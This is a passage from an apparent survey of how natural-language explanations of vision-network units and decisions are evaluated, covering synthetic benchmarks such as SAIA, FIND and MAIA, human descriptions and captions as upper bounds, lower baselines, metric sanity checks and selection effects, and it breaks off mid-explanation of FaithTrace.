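Suppose SAIA has concluded only that the bench detector favours wooden benches, and it tests this on ten wooden benches and ten others. Assume also that the generator and the detector work perfectly, and that one in ten benches is on a beach when the prompt doesn't specify a place. If the detector requires both attributes, only one of the wooden benches scores high. The other ten benches all score low, as predicted, so the predictiveness is 11/20, or 0.55, and SAIA has good reason to keep looking. If either attribute is enough, all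 ten wooden benches score high and the only wrong prediction is for the one metal bench on a beach, so the predictiveness is 19/20, or 0.95. The full description would score 1 in both cases, so under the "or" rule a description that omits one of the two attributes is only one image short of the upper bound.

Li and colleagues likewise suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. This would explain only one of its four failures under the "or" rule, because it found neither attribute in the other three. For the bench detector, SAIA's final description was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this description probably predicts many of the detector's scores without mentioning wood or beaches.

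### Earlier benchmarks with known answers

SAIA's use of purpose-built systems to test explanation methods came from work on text and numbers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions with known workings. An agent could try any inputs before describing the function. Some functions were formulas or operations on strings of letters. Others imitated units in a neural network. For these, the researchers asked a language model, Vicuna, whether a word was associated with a concept such as "road transport", and used its probability of answering yes as the unit's response.

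They then checked that these imitation units behaved as labelled. People listed ten related words for each of 140 concepts. The units' average response was 0.85 to these words and 0.08 to unrelated words. The units mostly matched their labels, but the "road transport" unit responded at 0.98 to "car" and "bus" and only 0.41 to "bicycle", although bicycles travel by road. Any benchmark with built-in behaviour needs a check like this, because an error in the construction makes the ground truth wrong for every method.

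*FIND* also used true descriptions to choose a judge. The judge reads a description of a function and must pick the example that fits it from a set of three, two of which come from other functions. A version of Vicuna trained for this task chose correctly more often than GPT-4 when given true descriptions, so *FIND* used it to grade the agents. A judge that makes mistakes even with the right description would lower every method's score, and the score for true descriptions measures how often this happens.

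The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Newer models would probably do better. On the imitation units, the agent succeeded 56% of the time when it had to find its own test words, and 89% of the time when it started with ten words, two of them related to the concept. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a unit that responds to spiders. Because the researchers knew the answers, they could tell that the agent failed because of its search, not because the concepts were too hard to describe.

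### MAIA and its human rivals

Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the approach to images using 85 synthetic units. Some units respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Some respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Grounding DINO supplies the response, as it does in SAIA's benchmark, and a second model, SAM, outlines the relevant part of the image. The concepts come from a collection of 60,000 human descriptions of real units.

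Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools as MAIA to describe a quarter of the units. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for the hardest. Online workers then chose which of two descriptions better matched the true label.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| Human experts against MILAN | 0.83 |
| MAIA against human experts | 0.53 |

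The last result is close to a tie. A quarter of 85 is about 21 units, and with ten judgments for each, a share of 0.53 could easily be due to chance. The experts also beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did, which suggests the experts were still slightly ahead, although they described fewer units.

The researchers also compared MAIA with experts on real units, which have no true label. GPT-4 wrote prompts based on all three descriptions of a unit, and a second copy of GPT-4 picked the prompts that fit each description best and least. The table shows the average response to images from the best-fitting prompts minus the average response to images from the worst-fitting ones, for two of the three networks in the study.

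| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

The experts did best on ResNet-152, but MAIA did better than the experts on CLIP, so expert descriptions would not have been a reliable upper bound. In an early layer of ResNet-152, the images that fit the experts' descriptions got a lower average response than the others, 0.46 compared with 0.64. This result covers only a handful of units. The experts may have been wrong about them, or the units may respond to something that is hard to put into words. The researchers could have checked this with a synthetic unit by comparing the descriptions with its true label.

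### FunnyBirds and networks that learn for themselves

Another option is to control the images and train an ordinary network on them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50 species of cartoon birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They can redraw any picture without the beak, for example, and measure how much the network's score for the species falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn pictures resemble ones the network was trained on.

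The researchers used the dataset to test 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Most of the methods highlight image regions or parts and don't produce text, but the measurements could also support a written description. If removing the beak causes by far the largest fall, "the network relies mainly on the beak" is a reasonable ground-truth description of a behaviour that nobody programmed.

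That description would be less certain than one of SAIA's built-in rules. Hesse and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they discuss these scores, because they estimate each part's importance by assuming that the network treats the parts separately. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing only one might change very little, so both would look unimportant. Removing them together would expose the mistake, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts.

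### Are built-in behaviours too simple?

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that real networks are messier. SAIA's detectors mostly follow one rule about one attribute. Their behaviour is easy to put into words because the rule starts as a phrase that the researchers give to SigLIP, whereas a learned unit doesn't start from a phrase.

Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They kept only concepts that their tools could outline consistently, which excluded units that detect edges and units that respond to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. Methods that struggle with such patterns therefore don't score lower on the benchmark.

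SAIA's instructions also hint at what to look for. They tell it to find a bias in the classifier and give two examples of good answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. White objects and beach settings are both among the benchmark's 18 types. The hint may not distort the comparison with the MAIA-style agent much, since that agent shares SAIA's tools, but it probably makes the benchmark easier than investigating an unfamiliar network, which may have no single bias to find.

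An agent can also fail to produce a description when it is run on learned units. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer language model on 100 hidden units from each of two networks. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 units in one network and about 20 in the other.

The reply to the objection is that researchers know the right answer only when they have built the behaviour. Without that knowledge, Li and colleagues could not have found that SAIA misses most "or" rules, because an incomplete description can still predict a detector's scores well. Realism may also matter less than it seems. Hesse and colleagues tried more photo-realistic birds with real backgrounds, and their results barely changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is somewhat reassuring about how the images look, but it doesn't address how simple the rules are.

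I find the objection persuasive against high scores but much less so against low ones. A method that reaches the upper bound on SAIA's detectors may still fail on a unit with no simple rule. But a method that can't discover a simple rule is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

For real networks such as CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, there is no known answer to check SAIA's descriptions against. SAIA described several attributes that these networks appeared to rely on, and Li and colleagues then collected real photographs with and without each one. The scores differed in the predicted direction every time, but by varying amounts. For pedestrians in YOLOv8, the difference was 0.21 on generated images and 0.42 on real ones. For wine glasses in CLIP, it shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. These results support SAIA's descriptions, especially the one about pedestrians, but they can't show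 whether another description would have predicted the scores better.

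## Human descriptions and captions as the upper bound

For most units in ordinary networks, nobody knows the true behaviour, so researchers often use descriptions or captions in its place. These texts are of three kinds. People may describe what the images that a unit responds to most strongly have in common. They may justify a picture's class, as in "it's a vase because it has a narrow neck". Or a person or a model may caption the picture. Only the first kind draws on evidence about the network, because whoever writes a justification or caption doesn't see how the classifier responded to the picture.

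### How MILAN's annotators described units

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected about 60,000 descriptions of the first kind to train MILAN. They chose 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, they found the 15 images it responded to most strongly and highlighted the regions where its response was in its top 1%. They then asked three online workers to each summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence. Workers had to pass a short test first, and each description took them about 30 seconds.

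MILAN learned from these texts. For a new unit, it looks for the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term counts against stock phrases.

The human descriptions then served as the reference for scoring. This table gives the average BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, for four networks that MILAN had not trained on. The last column compares the annotators with one another.

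| Network | MILAN and annotators | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions match human descriptions more closely than human descriptions match each other, but this doesn't mean that MILAN describes units better than people do. MILAN had an advantage if the scoring compared its description with the closest of the three human ones but averaged human agreement, shown in the last column, over pairs. Its descriptions are also shorter and more generic, so they overlap a little with almost any other description. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600.

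In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave every unit the label "depictions", which outscored all the real methods they tested. They called the human annotations used for scoring very noisy and advised against relying on them to evaluate descriptions. Other papers have relied on them to do so. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for an adapted image captioner and 0.382 for its own method. If a constant label can outscore real methods on these annotations, such small differences are weak evidence of which method is best.

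Some of the noise is reasonable disagreement. Three annotators described one unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second description may well be the best, since it roughly covers the other two, but a method that returned it would match few of their words.

### Why the strongest responses can mislead

Fifteen images out of a collection of 50,000 are the top 0.03%. Suppose the vase detector's top 15 all show huge bouquets of red roses, but the detector also responds, less strongly, to a vase with one tulip. All three annotators would probably write "vases of red roses" and agree almost perfectly. Their agreement shows that the top images look alike, but not that the description covers the rest of the unit's behaviour.

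The description can also be too broad. If the annotators write "vases", the top images won't show that this is too broad, because none of them contains an empty vase. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (another version of *Beyond Top Activations*), point out that rating a text against the top images measures only recall. It ignores the unit's weaker responses, as well as images that fit the text but don't activate the unit.

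The researchers estimated the correlation between a unit's response to an image and whether the image contains what the text describes, over the whole ImageNet validation set. Online workers marked whether images matched the text. Having three workers mark every image would have cost about $600 for a single pair of unit and text. By choosing the most informative images and combining ratings efficiently, the researchers covered 1,000 pairs for $720 in total.

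The study compared five methods, and the one designed to fit the full range of responses did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16 and the other three about 0.12. Two of those three use large language models, and the researchers blame their results partly on overly specific texts that describe only the strongest responses. The study didn't score human descriptions, but those written from the top 15 images probably have the same fault. People who can run their own experiments, like the experts who competed with MAIA, are better able to avoid it.

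### How well people describe current models

Human descriptions are also better for some networks than for others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six vision transformers, a common type of image network. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each network's internal signals into many features, each ideally responding to one thing. For each feature they described, participants saw a synthetic image designed to excite it, nine real images that produced strong responses, and heatmaps of where it responded. They wrote the description in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For each model, the researchers collected about 900 descriptions covering around 300 features.

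The study scores descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is CLIP's estimate of how well the text matches the most active parts of the nine images. The table calls this score "image match" to avoid confusion with plausibility in the sense of how convincing an explanation seems. Chance is 0.19, the average score for texts paired with the wrong feature's images. Agreement is the similarity in meaning between different people's texts.

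| Model | Training | Image match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The small differences in image match are proportionally larger once chance is subtracted. Human descriptions score 0.083 above chance on ViT-B and 0.063 on SigLIP, about a quarter less. A method could therefore come closer to the human score on SigLIP than on ViT-B without being any better, because the human descriptions are worse for SigLIP.

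Participants' confidence doesn't help identify good descriptions. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest agreement and the second-lowest image match. A researcher who kept only the confident descriptions as ground truth could therefore keep wrong ones.

In a separate task, participants clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, they scored 86 for ViT-B and 71 for DINOv2. Scores on both tasks were higher for models whose features respond to small, well-defined regions. The correlations are rough with only six models, but the pattern makes sense because it is hard to name something spread across a whole scene. Human texts are probably least reliable as an upper bound for features that respond this broadly.

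Human tests also need a measured lower baseline. An older test shows people examples of images that a unit responds to strongly and weakly, then asks which of two new images it responds to. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have reduced people to guessing. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the unit doesn't respond to. The first network had the higher published score, 83% against 80%, but the second was further above its own baseline.

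### Captions describe the picture, not the decision

"A blue vase of tulips on a wooden table by a window" may be a perfect caption, but it is a poor explanation of why the classifier chose "vase". It gives the table and the window the same weight as the tulips and leaves out the shape of the vase's neck. The classifier may have used any of these features, or none of them.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) drew an early distinction between describing an image and explaining its classification in *Generating Visual Explanations*. For a photograph of a western grebe, "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is an accurate description, but it would also fit a Laysan albatross. Their example explanation mentions the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye, which together distinguish the grebe.

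Even a human-written description explains only why the label fits the picture. Hendricks and colleagues call this a justification, as opposed to an introspective explanation of how the model reached its output. They chose justifications because they thought them more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. A bird expert's justification can be excellent even if the classifier relied only on the water in the picture.

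The training sentences came from an existing collection of bird descriptions, which, the paper stresses, were not written to explain a classification. A model that read only these human sentences named the right species, out of 200, 22% of the time. That is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but it shows how often an accurate description fails to identify the species. The human sentences would therefore have set a low upper bound in a test of how well a text identifies the class. The paper's generated sentences reached 59% with the same model, which had also helped to train the generator.

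### How much a caption leaves out

Captions also lose information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured how much with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A model first answers the questions while looking at the image. It then writes a caption, and a separate language model answers the same questions from the caption alone. GPT-5 got close to 98% from the images and about 9 percentage points less from its captions. For the leading commercial models the loss was 9 to 16 points, and for open models 11 to 32. It also depended on the type of image:

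| Captioning model | Natural photos | Documents | Shopping pages | Robotics scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably lose less. Part of the loss may also come from the separate model that reads the captions. The image scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be inflated, because a question entered the benchmark without human review only if both models had answered it correctly from the image.

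Increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points, but a further increase to 471 words added less than half a point. Giving the models a list of things to cover made most results worse, because they tended to fill in the list like a form. A caption used as an upper bound could therefore score high or low depending on the instructions its writer received, even if it were entirely true.

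Much of this loss comes from putting a picture into words, so it would make sense to score the image itself as another reference point. Suppose a judge model has to predict which new images will strongly activate a unit, once from the method's text, once from a human description, and once from the unit's top images. If the scores were 0.70, 0.78 and 0.90, the 0.12 gap between the last two would reflect information missing from the human description, and a better text might recover some of it. To evaluate an explanation of a single decision, the judge could see the photograph instead of its caption.

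The image score wouldn't be a maximum either. Pictures of vases with flowers don't show that the flowers are essential, so a good sentence about the flowers could score higher than the pictures.

### Who wrote the "ground truth"

Some ground-truth explanations are machine-written. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis introduce ImageNetX, a collection of about 144,000 explanations for ImageNet classes. They gave ChatGPT the name of each class, had it write 50 descriptions, and assigned each training description to three images of that class. ChatGPT never saw the images, so a description of a bird's red breast may accompany a photograph taken from behind.

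The effect is visible in the output of the model they trained on this and other collections. Its explanation for a photograph of a robin includes the bird's length, about 9–11 inches, which can't be determined from the photograph and is unlikely to be why a classifier chose "robin". Sammani and Deligiannis state in a footnote that explanations in this line of work add information about the predicted outcome and don't describe the model's decision process. A method that faithfully reported the classifier's reasons could therefore score worse against ImageNetX than a language model given only the class name.

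For their second collection, VQA-ParaX, ChatGPT turned existing paragraph-long image captions into questions, answers and explanations, so the content derives from the pictures but the reasoning doesn't come from people. Researchers who use a collection like this should say who or what wrote the texts, from what material, and with what instructions.

### Do human explanations deserve to be the standard?

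An early comparison comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, showed online judges a human explanation and a generated one and asked which better justified the answer. Three judges compared each of 500 pairs per system. A win earned two points, and a tie earned each side one. Each system's score was its points as a percentage of the human explanations' points, so 100 would mean the two did equally well. An older system scored 49.5 and the new one 55.6, which correspond to about 33% and 36% of all points, so judges still clearly preferred the human explanations.

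The judges rated how well a text justified the answer, so this is an upper bound on persuasiveness. Wu and colleagues warn that a system could convince people to accept a wrong answer by giving a reasonable explanation.

They also used human explanations as an explicit "upper bound" on how much explanations help the system choose the right answer. Accuracy was 74.2% without their method, 78.0% with generated explanations, 78.7% with human explanations borrowed from *similar questions*, and 80.2% with human explanations for the question at hand. The upper bound was thus only 1.5 points above the result with explanations written about other pictures, which suggests that the test depends only weakly on the information an explanation gives about the picture in question.

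Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, looked at text tasks and argued against simply treating human explanations as the gold standard. Two people can explain the same answer correctly in different words. The researchers instead measured whether human explanations helped a language model to answer. These are the accuracies of one model, T5, on four of their five datasets:

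| Dataset | No explanation | Explanation added, untrained reader | Explanation added, trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| CoS-E v1.0 (common-sense questions) | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 |

The "trained reader" had learned from examples that included explanations, and the "untrained reader" had not. On ComVE, human explanations improved the trained reader's score but brought the untrained reader's close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations in the explanations caused the untrained reader's poor result. In an image test judged by a language model, a low score for the human text could similarly result from a weakness in the judge.

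A very high score isn't necessarily a good sign either. An explanation can help a reader to reach 0.989 by giving the answer away.

### Making a human text a fairer reference

Several annotators are better than one, partly because individual workers make many mistakes. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers were wrong about 13% of the time when marking whether an image contained a concept, even for clear concepts such as lizards. These errors matter most for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and one worker reports it, the probability that it is present is only about 6% by Bayes' rule. If workers' errors are independent, the probability rises to 31% when two workers both report the concept, 75% when three do and 95% when four do.

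Descriptions need a different check, because there is no yes or no to count. One person's text can take the place of a method and compete against the others. With three human texts h₁, h₂ and h₃, a method's text m, and a similarity measure s, the two scores are

human score = average over i of s(hᵢ, the other two texts)

method score = average over i of s(m, the same two texts)

The human's and the method's descriptions are then each scored against two references, which removes the possible advantage in MILAN's comparison. If the human score is low, the annotators disagree, and the method's distance from any one of them means little. When the test involves the classifier, researchers can score each person's description separately and report the average and the spread. Picking the best of the three descriptions after seeing the scores would inflate the upper bound, unless the final score came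 from new images.

Human descriptions should also match the method's in length and detail. If a method writes four words and a human writes a paragraph, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both accuracy and length. Researchers could ask annotators to stay within the method's usual length, or score both a short and a long human version. Longer descriptions aren't always better, since each extra detail can make them too narrow.

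Finally, the class name should be scored by itself as a baseline. The robin explanation from *Uni-NLX* contains the words "american robin", so the name alone would raise its score on a test of how well a text matches the class. Suppose that "vase" scores 0.70 and "vase with flowers in it" scores 0.85. The extra words then add 0.15. If "vase with a narrow neck and a glazed surface" also scores 0.70, its details add nothing.

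## Scoring ground truth, methods and random text in the same way

Researchers have to score the ground truth exactly as they score the methods' texts, whether it is a class name, a built-in rule or a human description. Any difference in treatment affects the gap between their scores. Published evaluations often treat them differently, and the most common reason is that a method has already used the test, or something close to it, to choose its text.

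### The procedure in order

1. **Fix the settings before seeing any scores.** These are the prompt template, the image generator, the judge, the number of images per text and the threshold. If a setting needs tuning, researchers should tune it on units that they leave out of the results.
2. **Set aside the test images.** A method may use one set of images to find its explanation, but the test needs another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this because a method can otherwise fit its text to the quirks of particular images. For generated images, this means new random seeds and preferably a different generator.
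3. **Collect the texts for each unit.** These are the ground truth, each method's text and the lower baselines, all in the same template and under the same limit on length.
4. **Hide where each text came from.** A judge who knows which text is the ground truth may favour it. So may a researcher who redraws a bad image for the ground truth but not for the others.
5. **Score every text on the same units, with several random seeds.** Keeping the score for each unit makes it possible to compare two texts unit by unit.

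Practice on the test is the hardest thing to equalise. SAIA, for example, revises its drafts using a test much like the final one, while the ground truth is worded only once. Researchers could write as many wordings of the ground truth as the method has drafts, choose the one that scores best on practice images, and score it again on new images.

### What each lower baseline controls for

| Baseline | Example for the vase detector | What it controls for |
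|---|---|---|
| Random text on any subject | "Photographs taken at night" | What any text scores under this procedure |
| Random text from the method's own list of candidates | "Glazed surface" | The quality of the list, so that only the method's choice earns credit |
| Shuffled text, which the method wrote for another unit | "Striped fur" | The method's usual style, length and vocabulary |
| No text | The judge sees only the test images | What the judge can guess without help |
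| Class name alone | "Vase" | Credit for naming the class |

CoSy's random class names belong in the first row and are easy to beat, as the "pembroke" example showed. Texts picked at random from the method's own list are harder to beat, because they already suit the class.

The no-text baseline makes sense only when a judge predicts the classifier's responses. In tests that use an image generator, an empty prompt still produces an image, so it is equivalent to another random text.

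When the template contains the class name, the name itself can affect the score. Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to score texts of the form "a photo of [class name] showing [explanation]". On photographs classified by ResNet-50, randomly chosen explanations scored 0.308, and those from the best method scored 0.317. Much of the 0.308 may come from the class name, but measuring how much would require scoring the class name alone.

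### Testing the metric first

Equal treatment doesn't help if the final formula gives right and wrong texts similar scores. Most of these formulas compare the unit's responses to a set of images with labels that mark which of those images fit the text. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks, which damage the correct labels and test whether the score falls.

The missing labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a text that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many, which imitates a text that is too broad.

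Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show vases with flowers, and that a unit responds with 1 to those ten and 0 to the rest. The scores would be:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

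Recall can't detect the extra labels, and precision can't detect the missing ones. Accuracy hardly changes in either case because nearly all the images are irrelevant to both the unit and the text. CoSy's AUC falls clearly when the labels are too broad, but by less than 0.003 when half of them are missing.

For each unit, the researchers calculated

Δs = average score with damaged labels − score with correct labels

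on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the damage as detected if Δs was below −0.001. A measure passed if it detected the damage on more than 90% of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. They tried 18 measures. The table gives the detection rates on real units, from both vision and language models, for eleven of them.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
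|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails, favours broad texts |
| Correlation on top and random images | 88% | 60% | Fails, favours broad texts |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails, favours narrow texts |
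| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | Fails, favours narrow texts |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | Fails, favours narrow texts |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails both |

Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing labels test, which helps explain how a text like "a huge bouquet of red roses" could outscore a correct one. They fail mostly because units are active on few images. When a simulated unit was active on more than 10% of images, every measure except recall detected the extra labels, but many real units are active much less often.

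The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Correlation passes when the images are a fair sample, but fails when half of them are the images that activate the unit most strongly, a common way to save money, because it then behaves more like recall.

Tests that use generated images leave some labels missing, which a better formula can't fix. If the text is "vases", the 50 generated images count as fitting it and the control photographs count as not fitting, even those that contain a vase. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on such tests alone. A second test on labelled photographs, scored by correlation or IoU, would compensate for the missing labels.

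They also checked the measures against units whose correct concept is known, such as output units. They scored every unit with every candidate concept and calculated how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, IoU at 0.81, CoSy's AUC at 0.76, MAD at 0.70 and recall at 0.67. Correlation seems the safest default because cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average response.

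Researchers can run a small version of these checks on their own procedure before they score any method. For the vase detector, they would score the ground truth ("vases that hold flowers"), a description that is too broad ("vases") and one that is too narrow ("vases that hold red roses"). If the ground truth doesn't get the highest score, the procedure isn't ready to score methods.

### Choosing which images people rate

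Human tests that show raters only the images a unit responds to most strongly measure recall, so they can't detect when a text is too broad. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated correlation over the whole image collection.

Paying people to rate every image would have been too expensive, and a small random sample usually contains no images of a rare concept. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none.

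The researchers therefore chose the images unevenly. SigLIP first estimated how well the text fits each image. They then picked images with a probability q roughly proportional to

|unit's response × SigLIP's estimate|

after putting both quantities on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This favours images that should affect the correlation most. To correct for the uneven sampling, they gave each image a weight:

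estimated correlation = average of (p ÷ q) × response × human label

where p is the probability of picking the image in an even sample, and the responses and labels are again on the standard scale. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked counts one-tenth as much.

This reduced the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 30. Combining raters' answers with Bayes' rule reduced it by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes cut the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720, with two raters and 90 images for each text. The researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by 12% to 16% on average.

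Using SigLIP in the scoring may have favored the winning method, Linear Explanations, because SigLIP also helped to produce that method's explanations. In the scoring, SigLIP helped to choose the images and, in one version of the analysis, supplied the starting estimate for each label. With those estimates, Linear Explanations led the runner-up by 0.029 on ResNet-50 and 0.052 on a vision transformer. When every image started from the same estimate, the lead shrank to 0.021 and 0.028. The averages have standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Using one model to write explanations and another to help score them would remove the doubt about SigLIP's influence.

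### When a method chooses its text by the score

In other evaluations, the method and the test overlap much more. *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) introduced a method that explains a classifier's decisions without training on example explanations. A small network learns to turn each class name into the classifier's weights for that class. It can then turn any other text into similar weights, which show how closely the text matches the classifier's feature vector for an image. This match guides a language model as it writes 20 sentences per image.

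The method keeps the sentence with the best CLIP-Score, which measures how well a text matches an image according to CLIP. The researchers chose this score to avoid selecting by the same similarity that had guided the writing. But CLIP-Score is also one of the measures in their results. For ResNet-50, their method scored 30.56, while four versions of older, trained methods scored between 28.38 and 28.53.

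Choosing the best of 20 would raise the score even if the new method wrote no better than the old ones. For 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the highest is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of different sentences about one image had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, selection alone could account for the entire two-point lead. This is only a rough estimate because the real sentences aren't independent. Letting each older method write 20 sentences and keeping the best would show whether selection explains the lead.

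CLIP-Score also does not take the classifier into account, so in effect it scores explanations as captions. The older methods got exactly the same four scores for ResNet-50, DINOv2 and a vision transformer, because neither their texts nor CLIP's scoring depended on the classifier.

One of the paper's four measures does involve the classifier. It compares the classifier's feature vectors for the original image and for an image generated from the explanation.

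| Classifier | Older methods | New method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.703 to 0.710 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.440 to 0.450 | 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.354 to 0.362 | 0.314 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 0.427 to 0.440 | 0.372 |

On this measure, the new method only matches the older ones on ResNet-50 and does worse on the three transformers. Sammani and Deligiannis consider the measure a poor guide to meaning. They may be right, but the results give little support to the claim that the new explanations are more faithful.

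The evaluation used the images of ImageNet-X, which also contains explanations written by ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't score those explanations. They avoided measures based on shared words because a new method can't be expected to reproduce the dataset's phrasing. That is a good reason not to use the explanations as an answer key, but the researchers could still have scored them with CLIP-Score, which doesn't require matching wording. ChatGPT never saw the images, so its explanations would make a weak upper bound, but they would still show whether 30.56 is unusually high.

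### When a method supplies the images for its own test

TEXTER, the method that traced a "cat" prediction to whisker spots, was developed by Yamauchi and colleagues. It finds the six units that contributed most to the decision and generates a "concept image" that strongly activates them. It then selects the texts that best match this image from a list of 130 candidates. A rival method, Text-To-Concept, selects from the same list but matches the texts to the original photograph.

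The main evaluation measures how well the chosen texts match TEXTER's concept images. An appendix repeats it with the original photographs. These are the CLIP-Scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Texts chosen by | Match with concept images | Match with original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.2306 | 0.3079 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.2309 | 0.3174 |
| TEXTER | 0.2376 | 0.3108 |

Each method beats the other on the images it used to choose its texts, and the same is true for the other four networks. The table therefore confirms that both methods work as intended, but it can't show which gives the better explanation.

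The researchers argue that concept images capture what the classifier used. ResNet-50 assigned 83% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, though the figure for another network was only 48%. The ResNet-50 result gives the claim some support, but an image can belong to the right class without showing the features that mattered in the original photograph.

A test in the appendix avoids concept images. A segmentation model finds the region that each text refers to, and the researchers measure how the class score changes as they insert that region into a blank image or delete it from the original. TEXTER did best on all five networks, though sometimes narrowly. For ResNet-50, its insertion score was 0.490, compared with 0.482 for random texts and 0.481 for Text-To-Concept. The test can't easily distinguish texts that refer to almost the same pixels, such as "cat body"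 and "striped pattern". Still, it is better evidence for TEXTER than the main results are.

None of these tests includes a ground truth, and none is known for ResNet-50. Running TEXTER on a classifier deliberately trained to rely on a known feature would provide one. If the true description then scored lower than TEXTER's text against TEXTER's concept images, the problem would be with the images.

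### Search as a second upper bound

FaithTrace, from the 2026 paper by Yamauchi and colleagues, selects texts using the same score that is used to grade them. Its results are therefore useful as a reference point but not for a fair comparison with other methods.

The score measures whether moving the classifier's feature vector z towards a text t raises the class score. A simple formula, trained in advance, converts z into CLIP's space, where s(z, t) is the similarity between the image and the text. The calculation has three steps:

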